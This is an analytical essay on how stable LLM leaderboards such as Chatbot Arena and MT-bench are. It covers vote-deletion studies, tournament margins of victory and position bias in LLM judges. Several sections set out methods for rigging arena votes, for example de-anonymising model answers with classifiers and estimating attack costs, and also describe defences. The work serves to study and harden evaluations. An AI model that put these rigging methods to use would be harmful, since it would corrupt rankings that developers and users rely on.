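| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | An LLM | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
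| Vision Arena (questions about images) | Visitors | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | Visitors | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | Visitors | about 24,000 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

These votes date from 2023 to 2025. The two leaders on Chatbot Arena were GPT-4-1106-preview and GPT-4-0125-preview, from November 2023 and January 2024. The leaders on MT-bench, GPT-4 and Claude v1, are older. The table therefore shows how sensitive the ranking method can be, but it doesn't show how secure the leader is on today's leaderboard.

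Deleting three votes changed which models were in Chatbot Arena's top five, and deleting one was enough to change the top ten or the top twenty. Changing the top three took 29 deletions.

Random deletions are much less likely to change the top model. Huang and colleagues ran 100 trials, each deleting a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), and the leader stayed first in 77 of them. In every other collection, its leader stayed first in all 100 trials.

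We can also use the 77% figure to estimate how close the two leaders were. Deleting a random 1% of the votes typically shifts a score gap by about a tenth of its standard error, the usual measure of sampling uncertainty. For the leader to change in 23% of trials, the gap must have been only about 0.07 standard errors. Ordinary confidence intervals would have shown that this gap was too small to tell which model was better.

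Huang and colleagues also tested rankings based on confidence intervals, in which models can share a place. Changing the top of the Chatbot Arena list then took 29 deletions instead of two, which is still only 0.05% of the votes. Confidence intervals measure how much a ranking might vary with a new random sample of votes, but not whether a few particular votes decide it.

The number of deletions needed to change the top model depends heavily on the size of its lead. When the researchers removed all votes involving the leader's closest rival, it took 38 deletions. When they removed the models in second to fifth place, it took 63.

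### Why MT-bench was harder to change

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert judges, mostly graduate students, and carefully written questions, including mathematics and reasoning. They didn't test this explanation separately, and their other results suggest that expert judges aren't the only reason. In an earlier version of the study, which left out ties, an LLM judge replaced the experts on MT-bench, and changing the leader still required deleting 1.2% of the judgments, compared with 0.02% for human votes on Chatbot Arena.

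Percentages also make rankings with few models look more robust. A model's score depends mainly on its own votes, and with fewer models each one takes part in a larger share of all votes, so closing the same score gap takes a larger share of the total. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) identifies the model in each dataset whose removal should change the ranking most. That model took part in 30% of the comparisons on MT-bench but only 6% on Chatbot Arena.

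That would account for roughly a factor of five, while the percentages in the table differ by a factor of almost 800. Most of the difference probably comes from the size of the lead. In the version without ties, GPT-4 won 63% of its comparisons with Claude v1 when experts judged. Men's tennis, which involves neither expert judges nor written questions, gave a similar percentage to MT-bench. Deleting six of 278 matches among ten leading players changed who came first.

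### The two votes

One visitor to Chatbot Arena asked how to write Python classes that other people could install, and preferred Vicuna-13b's answer to GPT-4-0125-preview's. Another asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV, and preferred StripedHyena-Nous-7B to the same version of GPT-4. StripedHyena ranked 45th. The paper ranks Vicuna 43rd in one passage and 22nd in another.

Both preferences look odd. Vicuna's answer breaks off before the end, and many of StripedHyena's suggestions have little to do with C++. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, it rated GPT-4's clearly better both times. GPT-5.1 comes from the same company as GPT-4, so its rating is weak evidence, but the printed answers support the same conclusion. Broderick told MIT News that the voters may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention or been unsure.

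The paper names GPT-4-1106-preview as the leader before the deletion in one passage and GPT-4-0125-preview in another. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* also reports that GPT-4-0125-preview led and that GPT-4-1106-preview replaced it. But GPT-4-0125-preview lost both of the deleted votes, and deleting a model's losses raises its score, so it must have moved from second place to first.

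The confusion probably comes from the earlier version, in which GPT-4-0125-preview started in first place. In that version, deleting nine of its wins over GPT-4-1106-preview put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead. The treatment of ties was apparently enough to swap the two leaders before any votes were deleted.

The earlier version also reports that GPT-4-0125-preview won 55% of its decisive votes against GPT-4-1106-preview. So when ties counted, the top-scoring model, GPT-4-1106-preview, had lost its direct comparison with the runner-up. In a tournament, the arrow points from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview whether we count ties or drop them.

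### How an upset moves a score

A Bradley–Terry score depends on how a model's results compare with what the scores predict. Deleting an expected loss changes little, while deleting a surprising one changes more. As a rough approximation, deleting a loss to model z raises the score of model x by

P(x beats z) / I(x)

where P is the predicted probability and I(x) is the sum of P × (1 − P) over all of x's votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues use the same sum to approximate how precisely the votes determine a model's score.

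For a model with 1,000 votes against equal opponents, I(x) is 250. Deleting one loss to an equal opponent raises its score by 0.002, or about 0.35 points on Arena's scale. Deleting one loss to a model it should beat 95% of the time raises its score by about 0.66 points, so two such deletions can close a gap of 1.3 points.

Deleting a loss to the leader also lowers the leader's score. But GPT-4-1106-preview had more votes than any other model in the collection, so deleting one of its wins barely changed its score. This may explain why the search selected losses to much weaker models instead.

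By the same arithmetic, two votes would probably not change the top model on a leaderboard with more votes and a wider gap at the top. If two models each have 10,000 votes against roughly equal opponents, deleting one vote narrows the gap between them by at most about 0.07 points. Closing a seven-point gap, like the one at the top of Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026, would take about 100 deletions.

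### What the same votes do to a tournament

A tournament records only which model in each pair won more votes. If GPT-4-0125-preview had beaten Vicuna by 20 votes to 1, deleting the vote it lost would make the result 20–0, and it would still win the pair. The deletion would change the tournament only if the two models were tied or Vicuna led by one vote. The same applies to the deleted vote that GPT-4-0125-preview lost to StripedHyena.

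The collection's 64 models form 2,016 pairs, with only about 28 votes per pair on average, including ties. A single vote may therefore decide the result for some pairs, and an upset in one of them can distort a tournament more than it distorts the scores.

Suppose 64 models are ranked so that each beats every model below it, except that the model in 45th place beats the leader in the only vote between them. Both the uncovered set and the Banks set then contain the leader, the runner-up and the model in 45th place. The 45th-place model is included because it beats the leader, which beats every other model ranked above it. That single vote makes it a winner, although its Bradley–Terry score remains far below the leader's.

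Even when every pair has many votes, a tournament can depend on a narrow result that hardly affects the Bradley–Terry scores. The following invented examples have 1,000 votes on each pair. Because every pair has the same number of votes, the scores rank the models by total votes won.

| | Narrow majority | Narrow score gap |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 501–499 | 600–400 |
| X against Z | 800–200 | 600–400 |
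| Y against Z | 600–400 | 801–199 |
| Total votes won by X and Y | 1,301 and 1,099 | 1,200 and 1,201 |
| Highest Bradley–Terry score | X | Y |
| Changed votes needed for a different model to have the highest score | 102 | 1 |
| Condorcet winner | X | X |
| Changed votes needed to remove X from the uncovered set and the Banks set | 2 | 101 |

With the narrow majority, changing two votes makes Y the Condorcet winner, but X still leads by 198 votes in total because it did much better than Y against Z. The tournament does not include the size of X's win over Z.

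When the score gap is narrow, Y lost clearly to X but has the highest score only because it beat Z by so much. Changing one of Y's wins over X into a loss gives X the highest score, but removing X from the tournament's winners takes 101 changed votes. The two GPT-4 versions were in a similar position, since the one with the slightly higher score had lost to the other in direct comparison.

The scores can also poorly predict the results between two models without the leaderboard showing it. They gave yi-large-preview a 55% chance of beating yi-large, a version of the same model, but it won 65% of the 229 decisive votes between them. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the scores for such errors between related models, the leaderboard order hardly changed.

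Removing a model also affects the two methods differently. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed one influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, 28 others changed rank and the top ten changed substantially. In a tournament, the arrows between the remaining models would stay the same, but the winners could still change, because some models may have reached others only through the removed one.

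### Later checks

Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated the search on most of the same collections and also looked for the fewest votes to change instead of delete.

| Collection | Deletions found by Huang and colleagues | Deletions found by Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Changed votes found by Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, visitors | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 9 | 9 | 6 |
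| Vision Arena | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench, experts | 92 | 92 | 46 |

As expected, most collections needed roughly half as many changed votes as deletions to change the top model. Webdev Arena is the exception, with 179 deletions and 12 changes. Huang and colleagues had found a set of 18 deletions, which suggests that the later search missed a much smaller set. Differences in how the two teams handled ties may explain some of the smaller discrepancies between their results.

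The later study also tried a stricter test at one boundary in each ranking, such as the one between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena. The lower model's whole confidence interval had to end up above the other's. This took 13 times as many actions on average. At the Chatbot Arena boundary, the number of deletions rose from two to 19.

Neither MIT News nor The Decoder quotes a response from Arena to the vote-deletion study. Huang and colleagues suggest that arenas could ask voters how confident they are, filter out prompts that don't help distinguish models, and have a second person assess the votes.

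*Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) calculates a number of forged votes that a result can withstand, rather than searching for a small set of votes that overturns it. The method uses an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on the same model before every vote, at fair odds. If that model has no real advantage and all the votes are genuine, the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. A forged vote can multiply the gambler's money only by a limited factor, so the amount above 20 units determines how many votes could be forged without undermining the conclusion.

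This number is close to the plain count of votes for one pair. If a model wins 60 of every 100 votes, cancelling its lead takes 20 added votes or 10 changed ones per 100. In simulations with 8,000 votes at that win rate, Khosravi and Huo could typically certify the result against 17 forged votes or about 8 changed ones per 100. Their numbers are lower because they allow for chance in certifying that a model has a real advantage, while the vote-weighted margin takes the recorded majorities as given.

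In 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024, clear head-to-head results could withstand 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, or half as many changed votes. The closest of the four pairs that Khosravi and Huo followed over time could withstand about 200 forged votes. When they made claims about all pairs at once, they could not certify that GPT-4o was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even assuming every vote was genuine.

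## Manipulated votes: what it costs to make a losing model a winner

The vote-deletion studies measured how few votes need to be removed to displace a leader. A company with a weaker model might instead want to know how much it takes to get that model into the winner set. Brill and colleagues point out that if each result's weight is read as the bribe needed to reverse it, a loser's margin is the price of getting it into the winner set. In sport the money would go to teams or referees, and in an arena it would pay for votes.

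### Two losers among six models

In the six-model tournament, C, D, E and F are winners, and F has the highest margin, 2. A and B are losers.

B has margin −1 because it reaches every model except F, and reversing one result would give it a route to F. B could beat F directly, or it could beat C, which beats F. B would also reach F if A or E beat F, because B beats both of them.

If one judgment is reversed so that B beats F, the five models from B to F have three wins each. All five are then in the uncovered set with margin 1, so B is as secure as F, which was ahead of every other model before the reversal.

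A has margin −2. It beats no other model, and one win isn't enough because none of the others beats the remaining four. Wins over F and D are enough, since F beats B and E, and D beats C. Wins over F and C, F and E, or C and E also work, so A can get in without beating F, the model with the most wins.

### Beating the right group

A model A is uncovered exactly when every model that beats A loses to some model that A beats. To get a losing model A into the uncovered set, we therefore need to reverse enough judgments that, after the reversals, every model that still beats A loses to at least one model that A beats.

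A losing model x can be made a winner with the fewest possible reversals by changing only its own losses to wins. Reversing results between other models can also help, as when E's win over F lets B in, but it never lowers the number needed. Suppose a reversal set for x turns z's win over y into a win for y. This can help x only by letting it reach z through y. We can instead leave that result alone and give x a win over z, which lets x reach z directly and uses no more reversals.

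If the field has a Condorcet winner, a losing model only has to beat that model to become a winner, so every loser has margin −1, as in a field without cycles. Losers need to beat a larger group of models only in fields without a Condorcet winner.

### At most eight reversals among 427 models

Brill and colleagues prove that a loser among n models never needs more than log₂ n reversals, rounded up, under either the uncovered set or the Banks set. The proof repeatedly gives x a win over its strongest remaining opponent:

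1. List the models that beat x.
2. Find the model y on the list that beats the most others on the list. Since the models on the list win half of their results against one another on average, y beats at least half of the others.
3. Reverse x's loss to y, and cross off y and every model that y beats.
4. Repeat with the remaining models until the list is empty.

Each chosen model beats those chosen before it, because otherwise it would no longer be on the list. The chosen models can therefore be ranked, with x above them all. Every model outside this group loses to at least one member, so x is in the Banks set and hence in the uncovered set.

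Arena's text leaderboard had 427 models in November 2026, for which the bound is 9, but eight reversals are enough. Even if all 426 other models beat x, the steps shrink the list to at most 212, 105, 52, 25, 12, 5, 2 and then 0. In general, we can round log₂ n down instead of up, because each step removes y as well as half of the others. This tightens the earlier limits for ten and thirty models from −4 and −5 to −3 and −4.

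The rounded-down limit is exact for eight models. One example is a ring of seven models, each of which beats those one, two and four places ahead, plus an eighth model that loses to all seven. For any two models in the ring, a third beats both, so the eighth model needs three wins, which equals log₂ 8.

For larger fields, Brill and colleagues use a 1963 result by Erdős, which implies that the number of reversals needed in some tournaments grows in proportion to log n. For example, if a model loses to 426 others whose results against one another are coin flips, the probability that four reversals are enough is at most 0.2%.

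Other rules require very different numbers of reversals. One reversal is always enough to put a loser in the top cycle. The Copeland set can require n − 2 reversals, or 425 for 427 models, if the loser has no wins and the leader has no losses. In that case, one reversal is enough for the uncovered set and the Banks set.

### Finding the cheapest way in

We can find a loser's margin under the uncovered set by trying every group of new wins, starting with the smallest. For the last of 427 models, there are 90,525 pairs and about 12.8 million triples, which a computer can check quickly. Ruling out every group of seven would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ checks.

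Because the groups never need more than log₂ n members, the running time is quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any fixed power of n, but much more slowly than the number of all possible groups. Brill and colleagues show that the problem is at least as hard as finding the smallest group in a tournament such that everyone outside it loses to at least one member. Researchers don't expect a polynomial-time algorithm for that problem, but it is probably not NP-hard. If it were, every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm.

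The problem becomes NP-hard when some reversals are weighted more heavily than others. Brill and colleagues prove this by reduction from set cover, which Döring and Peters also used for the weighted uncovered set. They represent each set by a model that beats the models representing its items. The losing model can already reach the set models but not the item models. Reversing its losses to the set models has a low weight and every other reversal has a very high weight, so the lowest-weight way to make it win is to reverse its losses to the models for the smallest collection of sets that covers every item.

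The limit of log₂ n reversals doesn't cap the total cost when some reversals cost more than others. There is still a small group of models such that every other model loses to at least one of them, but reversing the losing model's result against a member of that group may be too expensive. When every reversal costs the same, the halving method quickly finds a set of at most log₂ n results to reverse, even under the Banks set, where finding the smallest such set is NP-hard.

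### Joining the winners or replacing them

Getting into the winner set leaves room for other winners. To be the only winner under either rule, a model has to beat everyone.

If some model beats x, starting the earlier search for a Banks winner from x leads to a Banks winner that beats x. Every Banks winner is also uncovered, so x is not the only winner under either rule. To become the only winner, a model therefore needs all its losses reversed, which takes exactly one reversal per loss.

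| Losing model | Reversals to join the winners | Reversals to be the only winner |
|---|---|---|
| B, among the six models | 1 | 3 |
| A, among the six models | 2 | 5 |
| A model that loses to the whole ring of seven | 3 | 7 |
| The last of 427 models in a field without cycles | 1 | 426 |

Someone who wants to advertise a model as "one of the winners" may need to reverse very few judgments, but making it the undisputed best can take hundreds of reversals.

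### Few reversals, many votes

Reversing a single judgment can require changing many votes, because the most useful models to beat are usually strong. On Arena's November leaderboard, Granite 4.1 8B had 1,305 points and the leader had 1,527. These scores imply that Granite would win about 22% of decisive votes between the two. If the leader won 782–218, reversing the result would take 283 changed votes. If the leader also beat every other model, this one reversal would make Granite a winner.

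Two reversals can require fewer votes than one. Suppose three models have 1,000 votes on each pair. The leader beats the runner-up by 505–495 and the third model by 700–300, and the runner-up beats the third model by 560–440. The third model can become a winner by beating the leader, which takes 201 changed votes. It can also become one with 67 changed votes, 61 to make it beat the runner-up and 6 to make the runner-up beat the leader. This second option reverses the result between the leader and the runner-up, so the rule that new wins for the loser are enough applies only when every reversal takes the same number of votes.

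An attacker in an arena can't choose which models to compare. If the platform showed all pairs of 427 models equally often, a particular pair would come up once in 90,951 battles on average. Reversing Granite's 78–22 loss to the leader would take 57 added votes, and so about 5.2 million battles. Arena shows new and leading models more often, which would lower this number.

Pairs with few or no votes are the easiest to manipulate. A single vote on such a pair can make a weak model a winner, as in the earlier 64-model example.

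### Simulated vote rigging

Published studies of vote rigging concern Bradley–Terry scores. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) first tested whether an attacker could tell which model wrote an anonymous answer. Simple statistical classifiers recognised most of the 22 models with more than 95% accuracy. The study then used about 1.7 million real votes to simulate an attacker who votes for one model whenever it seems to be present and otherwise abstains.

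Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes. Since the model appeared in only a small share of battles, the attacker had to go through about 45,000 battles to cast them. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes and 206,000 battles. Voting against the leader took slightly fewer votes than voting for the runner-up, and 557 were enough to push the leader into second place.

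These numbers don't apply to tournaments, where only reversed majorities count. If 129 models meet equally often, 45,000 battles include only about five between any two models. Five votes could reverse a majority that is very close or based on few votes, but they are unlikely to reverse a clear one.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, exploited the fact that all the scores come from one fit, so a vote between two models can change the rank of a third. In simulations with 129 models, an attacker who used every battle raised the promoted model about ten places with 20,000 votes. Using only battles that included the promoted model raised it about four. Using every battle still raised it five or six places when it never appeared in any of them.

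Min and colleagues write that hundreds of votes can improve a ranking, but most of their results are for 20,000 votes. They count every battle as a vote, so the 20,000 is comparable to the other study's 45,000 battles, not to its 696 votes. The promoted models started well below the top. In a more realistic test, the attacker had to guess which models were answering. With 25 models and about 23,000 votes, the average gain in that test was three to five places.

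In a tournament, changing the result between two other models can also make a losing model a winner, but 20,000 votes spread over the 8,256 pairs of 129 models come to only two or three per pair. That could change many results where pairs have few votes, but almost none where they have hundreds.

### Defences against rigged votes

Both teams told Arena about the problem in 2024, before publishing. In a note in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. It already used bot protection, limits on the number of votes and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and further tests to tell people from bots.

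Such measures work by making an attack more expensive. The study estimates that an attack on a platform with no defences would cost about $440, nearly all of it for training the classifiers. If the platform ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would need a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each, or about $99,000 for 45,000 battles. This defence may not work against a company promoting its own model, because the company could mark the model's answers in a way that only it can recognise.

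Screening for unusual voters is less reliable. It caught simulated attackers who voted at random when their model was absent, but not those whose other votes followed the public ranking. The study suggests publishing slightly altered scores, so that attackers copy the wrong ranking and become easier to detect. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the leaderboard less accurate.

Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards votes for a model if the scores give its opponent more than a 70% chance of winning. The strongest attack still gained six places, compared with ten under a much looser filter. Such a filter would be risky for a tournament, because if a low-scoring model beats a higher-scoring one head to head, the filter would discard its wins and reverse a correct result.

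### Testing many variants in private

A company can also improve its position without false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 private models on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Arena published scores only for models that became public, so a company could test many variants and release the one with the highest score.

Every score is partly luck, and the highest of many scores is likely to include a lot of good luck, which biases the released model's Bradley–Terry score upwards. To measure the effect, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

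The paper also simulated the gain from testing more variants, but its figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points for ten variants, and another gives about 50 points for twenty. In its reply, Arena objected that these gains depend on how different the simulated variants were assumed to be. It estimated the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the bias disappears as new votes come in. It also said that any company may test several variants, and that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped.

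Arena's estimate is plausible for variants of equal quality. With 3,000 votes against similar opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 such scores is on average about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 would be about 22 points too high, which is more than the gap between first and fifth place on the November 2026 leaderboard. Overlapping intervals don't refute the criticism, because picking the best score takes advantage of this uncertainty.

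The software developer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first public response ignored the main issue, which was that companies could leave their lower scores unpublished. Arena's April 2026 policy still lets companies test several variants privately, but it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after its release. If the earlier votes still count, some of the bias remains. For example, a score that is 22 points too high after 1,000 votes would still be about 7 points too high after 2,000 new ones.

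Private testing could affect a tournament even more. Suppose the leader beats every other model, and each of 27 variants has a 45% chance of winning each vote against it. With 100 votes per variant, each has about a 13% chance of winning a majority. The chance that at least one does is about 98%, and releasing that variant puts it in the uncovered set and the Banks set. The margin of victory doesn't measure this risk, because it starts from the recorded results and nobody has changed them. If the released variant faced the leader in 100 new votes, its chance of winning a majority would again be about 13%.

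### Training on the test

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, studied benchmarks made up of many tasks. They treat each task as a voter that ranks the models by score, so training a model on a task's questions counts as bribing that voter to rank the model first. They counted how many tasks each model would have to be trained on to win the benchmark, assuming that training on a task gives the model a perfect score on it and leaves all other scores unchanged.

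They used MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table shows how many tasks it would take to move the median model to the top, and the share of models on BIG-Bench Hard that five or fewer tasks could move there.

| Ranking rule | MMLU (22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models) | Models needing at most five BIG-Bench Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 | 0.98% |
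| Median score | 23 | 12 | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 | 0.49% |

A model's mean win rate is the share of models it matches or beats on each task, averaged over tasks. Apart from ties, this gives the same order as Bradley–Terry scores when every pair has the same number of comparisons. For a typical model, mean win rate was by far the hardest rule to manipulate. Among models already close to the top, pairwise majority was at least as hard, since the fewest models could reach first place under it with five tasks.

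Under pairwise majority, the model has to match or beat each rival on at least half of the tasks. Training on any half of them, 29 subjects on MMLU or 12 tasks on BIG-Bench Hard, is therefore always enough. The median model needed that many on both benchmarks.

These numbers are too high for the uncovered set because Gordienko and colleagues require that the model not lose to any rival. Both benchmarks have a Condorcet winner, so a losing model only has to beat that winner to become uncovered, however it does against the other models. If it beats the winner on 9 of the 24 BIG-Bench Hard tasks and loses the other 15, training on four of those 15 is enough.

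The margin of victory also counts each reversed pairwise result separately, even if the same training reversed several of them. Training on one task improves the model's record against every rival that was ahead of it on that task, so training on four tasks could reverse dozens of results.

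## A round robin scored by an LLM judge: cycles and random errors

An evaluation can contain wrong results even if nobody rigs it. An LLM judge may pick the worse answer, or change its verdict when we ask again or swap the order of the answers. In a round robin, such errors can produce cycles.

Cycles can occur in the verdicts on a single question or in the majority results over many questions, but only the majority results enter the tournament. Suppose a judge ranks three models A, B, C on one question, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on a third. Its verdicts on each question are consistent, but the majority results form a cycle, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two questions to one. Conversely, circular verdicts on some questions need not produce a cycle in the majority results. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on 10 of 100 questions and ranks the models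 A, B, C on the other 90, A beats B and B beats C by 100 to 0, and A beats C by 90 to 10.

### Cycles on single questions

The three pairwise verdicts among three models can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a judge that picked winners at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples. Several teams have measured how far below 25% the rate is for real judges.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge normally compares each model's answers with those of one fixed baseline model. They had the judge compare every pair of models within four sets of three. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight systems' summaries of 30 documents and asked about each pair three times. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions. In *Pair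 Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small judges compare 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality.

| Study | Judge | Share of triples with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Gupta and Kumar (coherence of summaries) | Four judges | 0.8–4.1% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
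| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama 4 | 12.2% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini 2.5 | 15.3% |
| Brocai and Becker | Six judges | 0.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to coin flips whichever models it compared. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when all three models were similarly strong.

The rates depend heavily on how a study treats ties. Brocai and Becker showed each pair in both orders and counted a tie if the verdict changed, so a cycle required three verdicts that each stayed the same in both orders. In most of the inconsistencies they found, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. This happened in 4% to 29% of triples. It need not be a mistake, because two differences too small to notice can add up to one large enough to notice. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts this pattern as inconsistent, along with triples in which A beats B and B beats C, but A only ties with C.

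*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 68% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but this is a share of answers rather than triples. An answer counts if it belongs to a group of at least three whose members can all reach one another through chains of wins and ties. If A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C, all three count. One long chain can also put most of the answers to a question in the same group, even if few triples are cycles.

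Gupta and Kumar warn that low average rates hide problems, because between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. Much of this follows from the number of triples per document. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so the rate of 0.8% for Llama 3.1 70B means about 0.45 cycles per document. If these cycles fell at random, about 36% of documents would have at least one, close to the actual 33%. The warning fits Mistral Small better, since it averaged 2.3 cycles per document but had none on half of them. On its worst document, 17 of the 56 triples were cycles, and the maximum possible with eight summaries is 20.

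### Why removing cycles does little

To clean training data for judges, Yu and colleagues ranked the answers within each of their groups by number of wins and dropped the verdicts that contradicted this order, which left about 80% of the data. Training on the cleaned data reduced the share of answers in such groups from 64% to 51%, but agreement with human verdicts rose by only 0.6%.

Gupta and Kumar instead tried to repair the results by using the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the judge's verdicts. Compared with ranking by number of wins, this put one more pair of systems in the same order as the human ratings for one judge, put one fewer in that order for another, and made no difference for the other two. A judge's results can therefore become more consistent without becoming much more accurate.

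The number of cycles also reveals little about margins. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one model beats the other two. We can therefore count the cyclic triples among n models from the number of wins w of each model:

cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all models

The six-model tournament with four winners has 20 − 16 = 4 cyclic triples. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, divide the number of cyclic triples by the maximum possible and subtract the result from 1. Kendall and Smith introduced this "coefficient of consistency" to assess human judges. It is 1 for a tournament without cycles and 0 for a tournament with as many cyclic triples as possible.

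Because the coefficient uses only win counts, it is the same for any two tournaments with the same win counts, even if their margins differ. Two of the earlier examples have seven models with three wins each, so both have 14 cyclic triples and a coefficient of 0. In the ring where each model beats those one, two and four places ahead, every model has margin 2 under the uncovered set. In the other example, only model g has margin 2.

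### Answer order and repeated runs

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave 13 judges six answers to each of 650 questions and showed them every pair in both orders. The six answers came from six models of very different strength in the easier version, and from a single model in the harder one. For each question, the researchers calculated how few of a judge's 30 verdicts would have to change for all 30 to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. The table gives the results for three of the judges and for 20 graduate students, who judged a sample of 50 questions.

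| Judge | Pairs with conflicting verdicts, easier | Pairs with conflicting verdicts, harder | Changes needed per question, easier | Changes needed per question, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14% | 44% | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| Graduate students | 15% | 33% | 2.2 | 6.5 |

The number of changes resembles a margin of victory, but it measures how far the verdicts are from any consistent ranking, whereas a margin of victory measures how far one winner is from losing its place. Each pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder version, 25% of pairs have conflicting verdicts, and they account for at least 3.75 of the 4.1 changes, which leaves at most 0.35 for other inconsistencies. The students' figures aren't directly comparable because different students judged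 the two orders, so those figures also include disagreement between people.

The direction of the order effect can differ between tasks. When GPT-5.4 mini gave conflicting verdicts in Brocai and Becker's tests, it chose the first text in 97% of cases for school texts but in only 3% for student essays. A correction based on one task could therefore make the results worse on another.

An order effect can decide a pairwise result. Suppose A's answers are better than B's on 55% of questions, and the judge picks the better answer on 80% of questions but picks whichever answer comes first on the other 20%. If A always comes first, it wins 64% of the judgments. If B always comes first, A wins only 44% and loses the pair. If the judge sees both orders, A wins 54%, so it wins the pair, but by slightly less than if the judge always picked the better answer.

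In tests by Xu and colleagues, showing GPT-4-Turbo both orders led to 17% to 44% fewer contradictions than choosing the order at random. It didn't help GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose verdicts depended on order in at least one of the three comparisons on over 96% of questions. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on questions where none of its verdicts depended on order. Xu and colleagues suggest that a judge may apply different criteria to different pairs. Feng and colleagues found some support for this. When they had the judge write down its criteria once per question and use them for every pair, conflicts between the two orders fell by 16%.

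A judge can also avoid cycles and still be unreliable. If it answered each run's comparisons from a new random ranking, no run would contain a cycle, but the rankings would differ from run to run. Pokharel and colleagues tested three small models on ranking homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama 3 8B had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen2.5 7B gave the most similar rankings when the researchers repeated the process, even though it had the most cycles on three of the datasets. Each run used a different random 40% of the pairs, so some of the disagreement between runs comes from the choice of pairs.

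### Cycles in the majority results

Cycles mostly disappear when we combine many questions. Xu and colleagues ran a full round robin of 20 models with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, asking it to compare each pair of answers twice in each order. None of the 1,140 triples of models formed a cycle. When they asked only once, in a random order, cycles appeared but were rare.

Random errors in single judgments pull a majority towards a tie, but on average they don't reverse it. If one model's answers are better on 60% of questions and the judge picks the wrong answer 20% of the time, that model still wins 56% of the judgments. With enough questions, the better model almost always wins the comparison. Errors are likely to reverse the majority only if the true result is close, there are few questions, or the errors favour one model.

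Even without cycles, the win rates didn't fit a single strength number for each model. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% against GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. From these rates, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. On benchmarks with a fixed baseline, such discrepancies can make the ranking depend on which baseline is chosen. When Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models against each possible baseline in turn, only four kept the same rank every time.

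They recommend a round robin with Bradley–Terry scores instead. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. They also offer a method that needs fewer comparisons. It compares a new model with about log₂ M of the M models already ranked, choosing opponents close to the new model's estimated strength. For 20 ranked models, this means five opponents. The resulting scores were nearly as good as those from the full round robin, but the new model has no results against the other 15 models. To compute its margin of victory, we would have to get those results or treat them as unknown.

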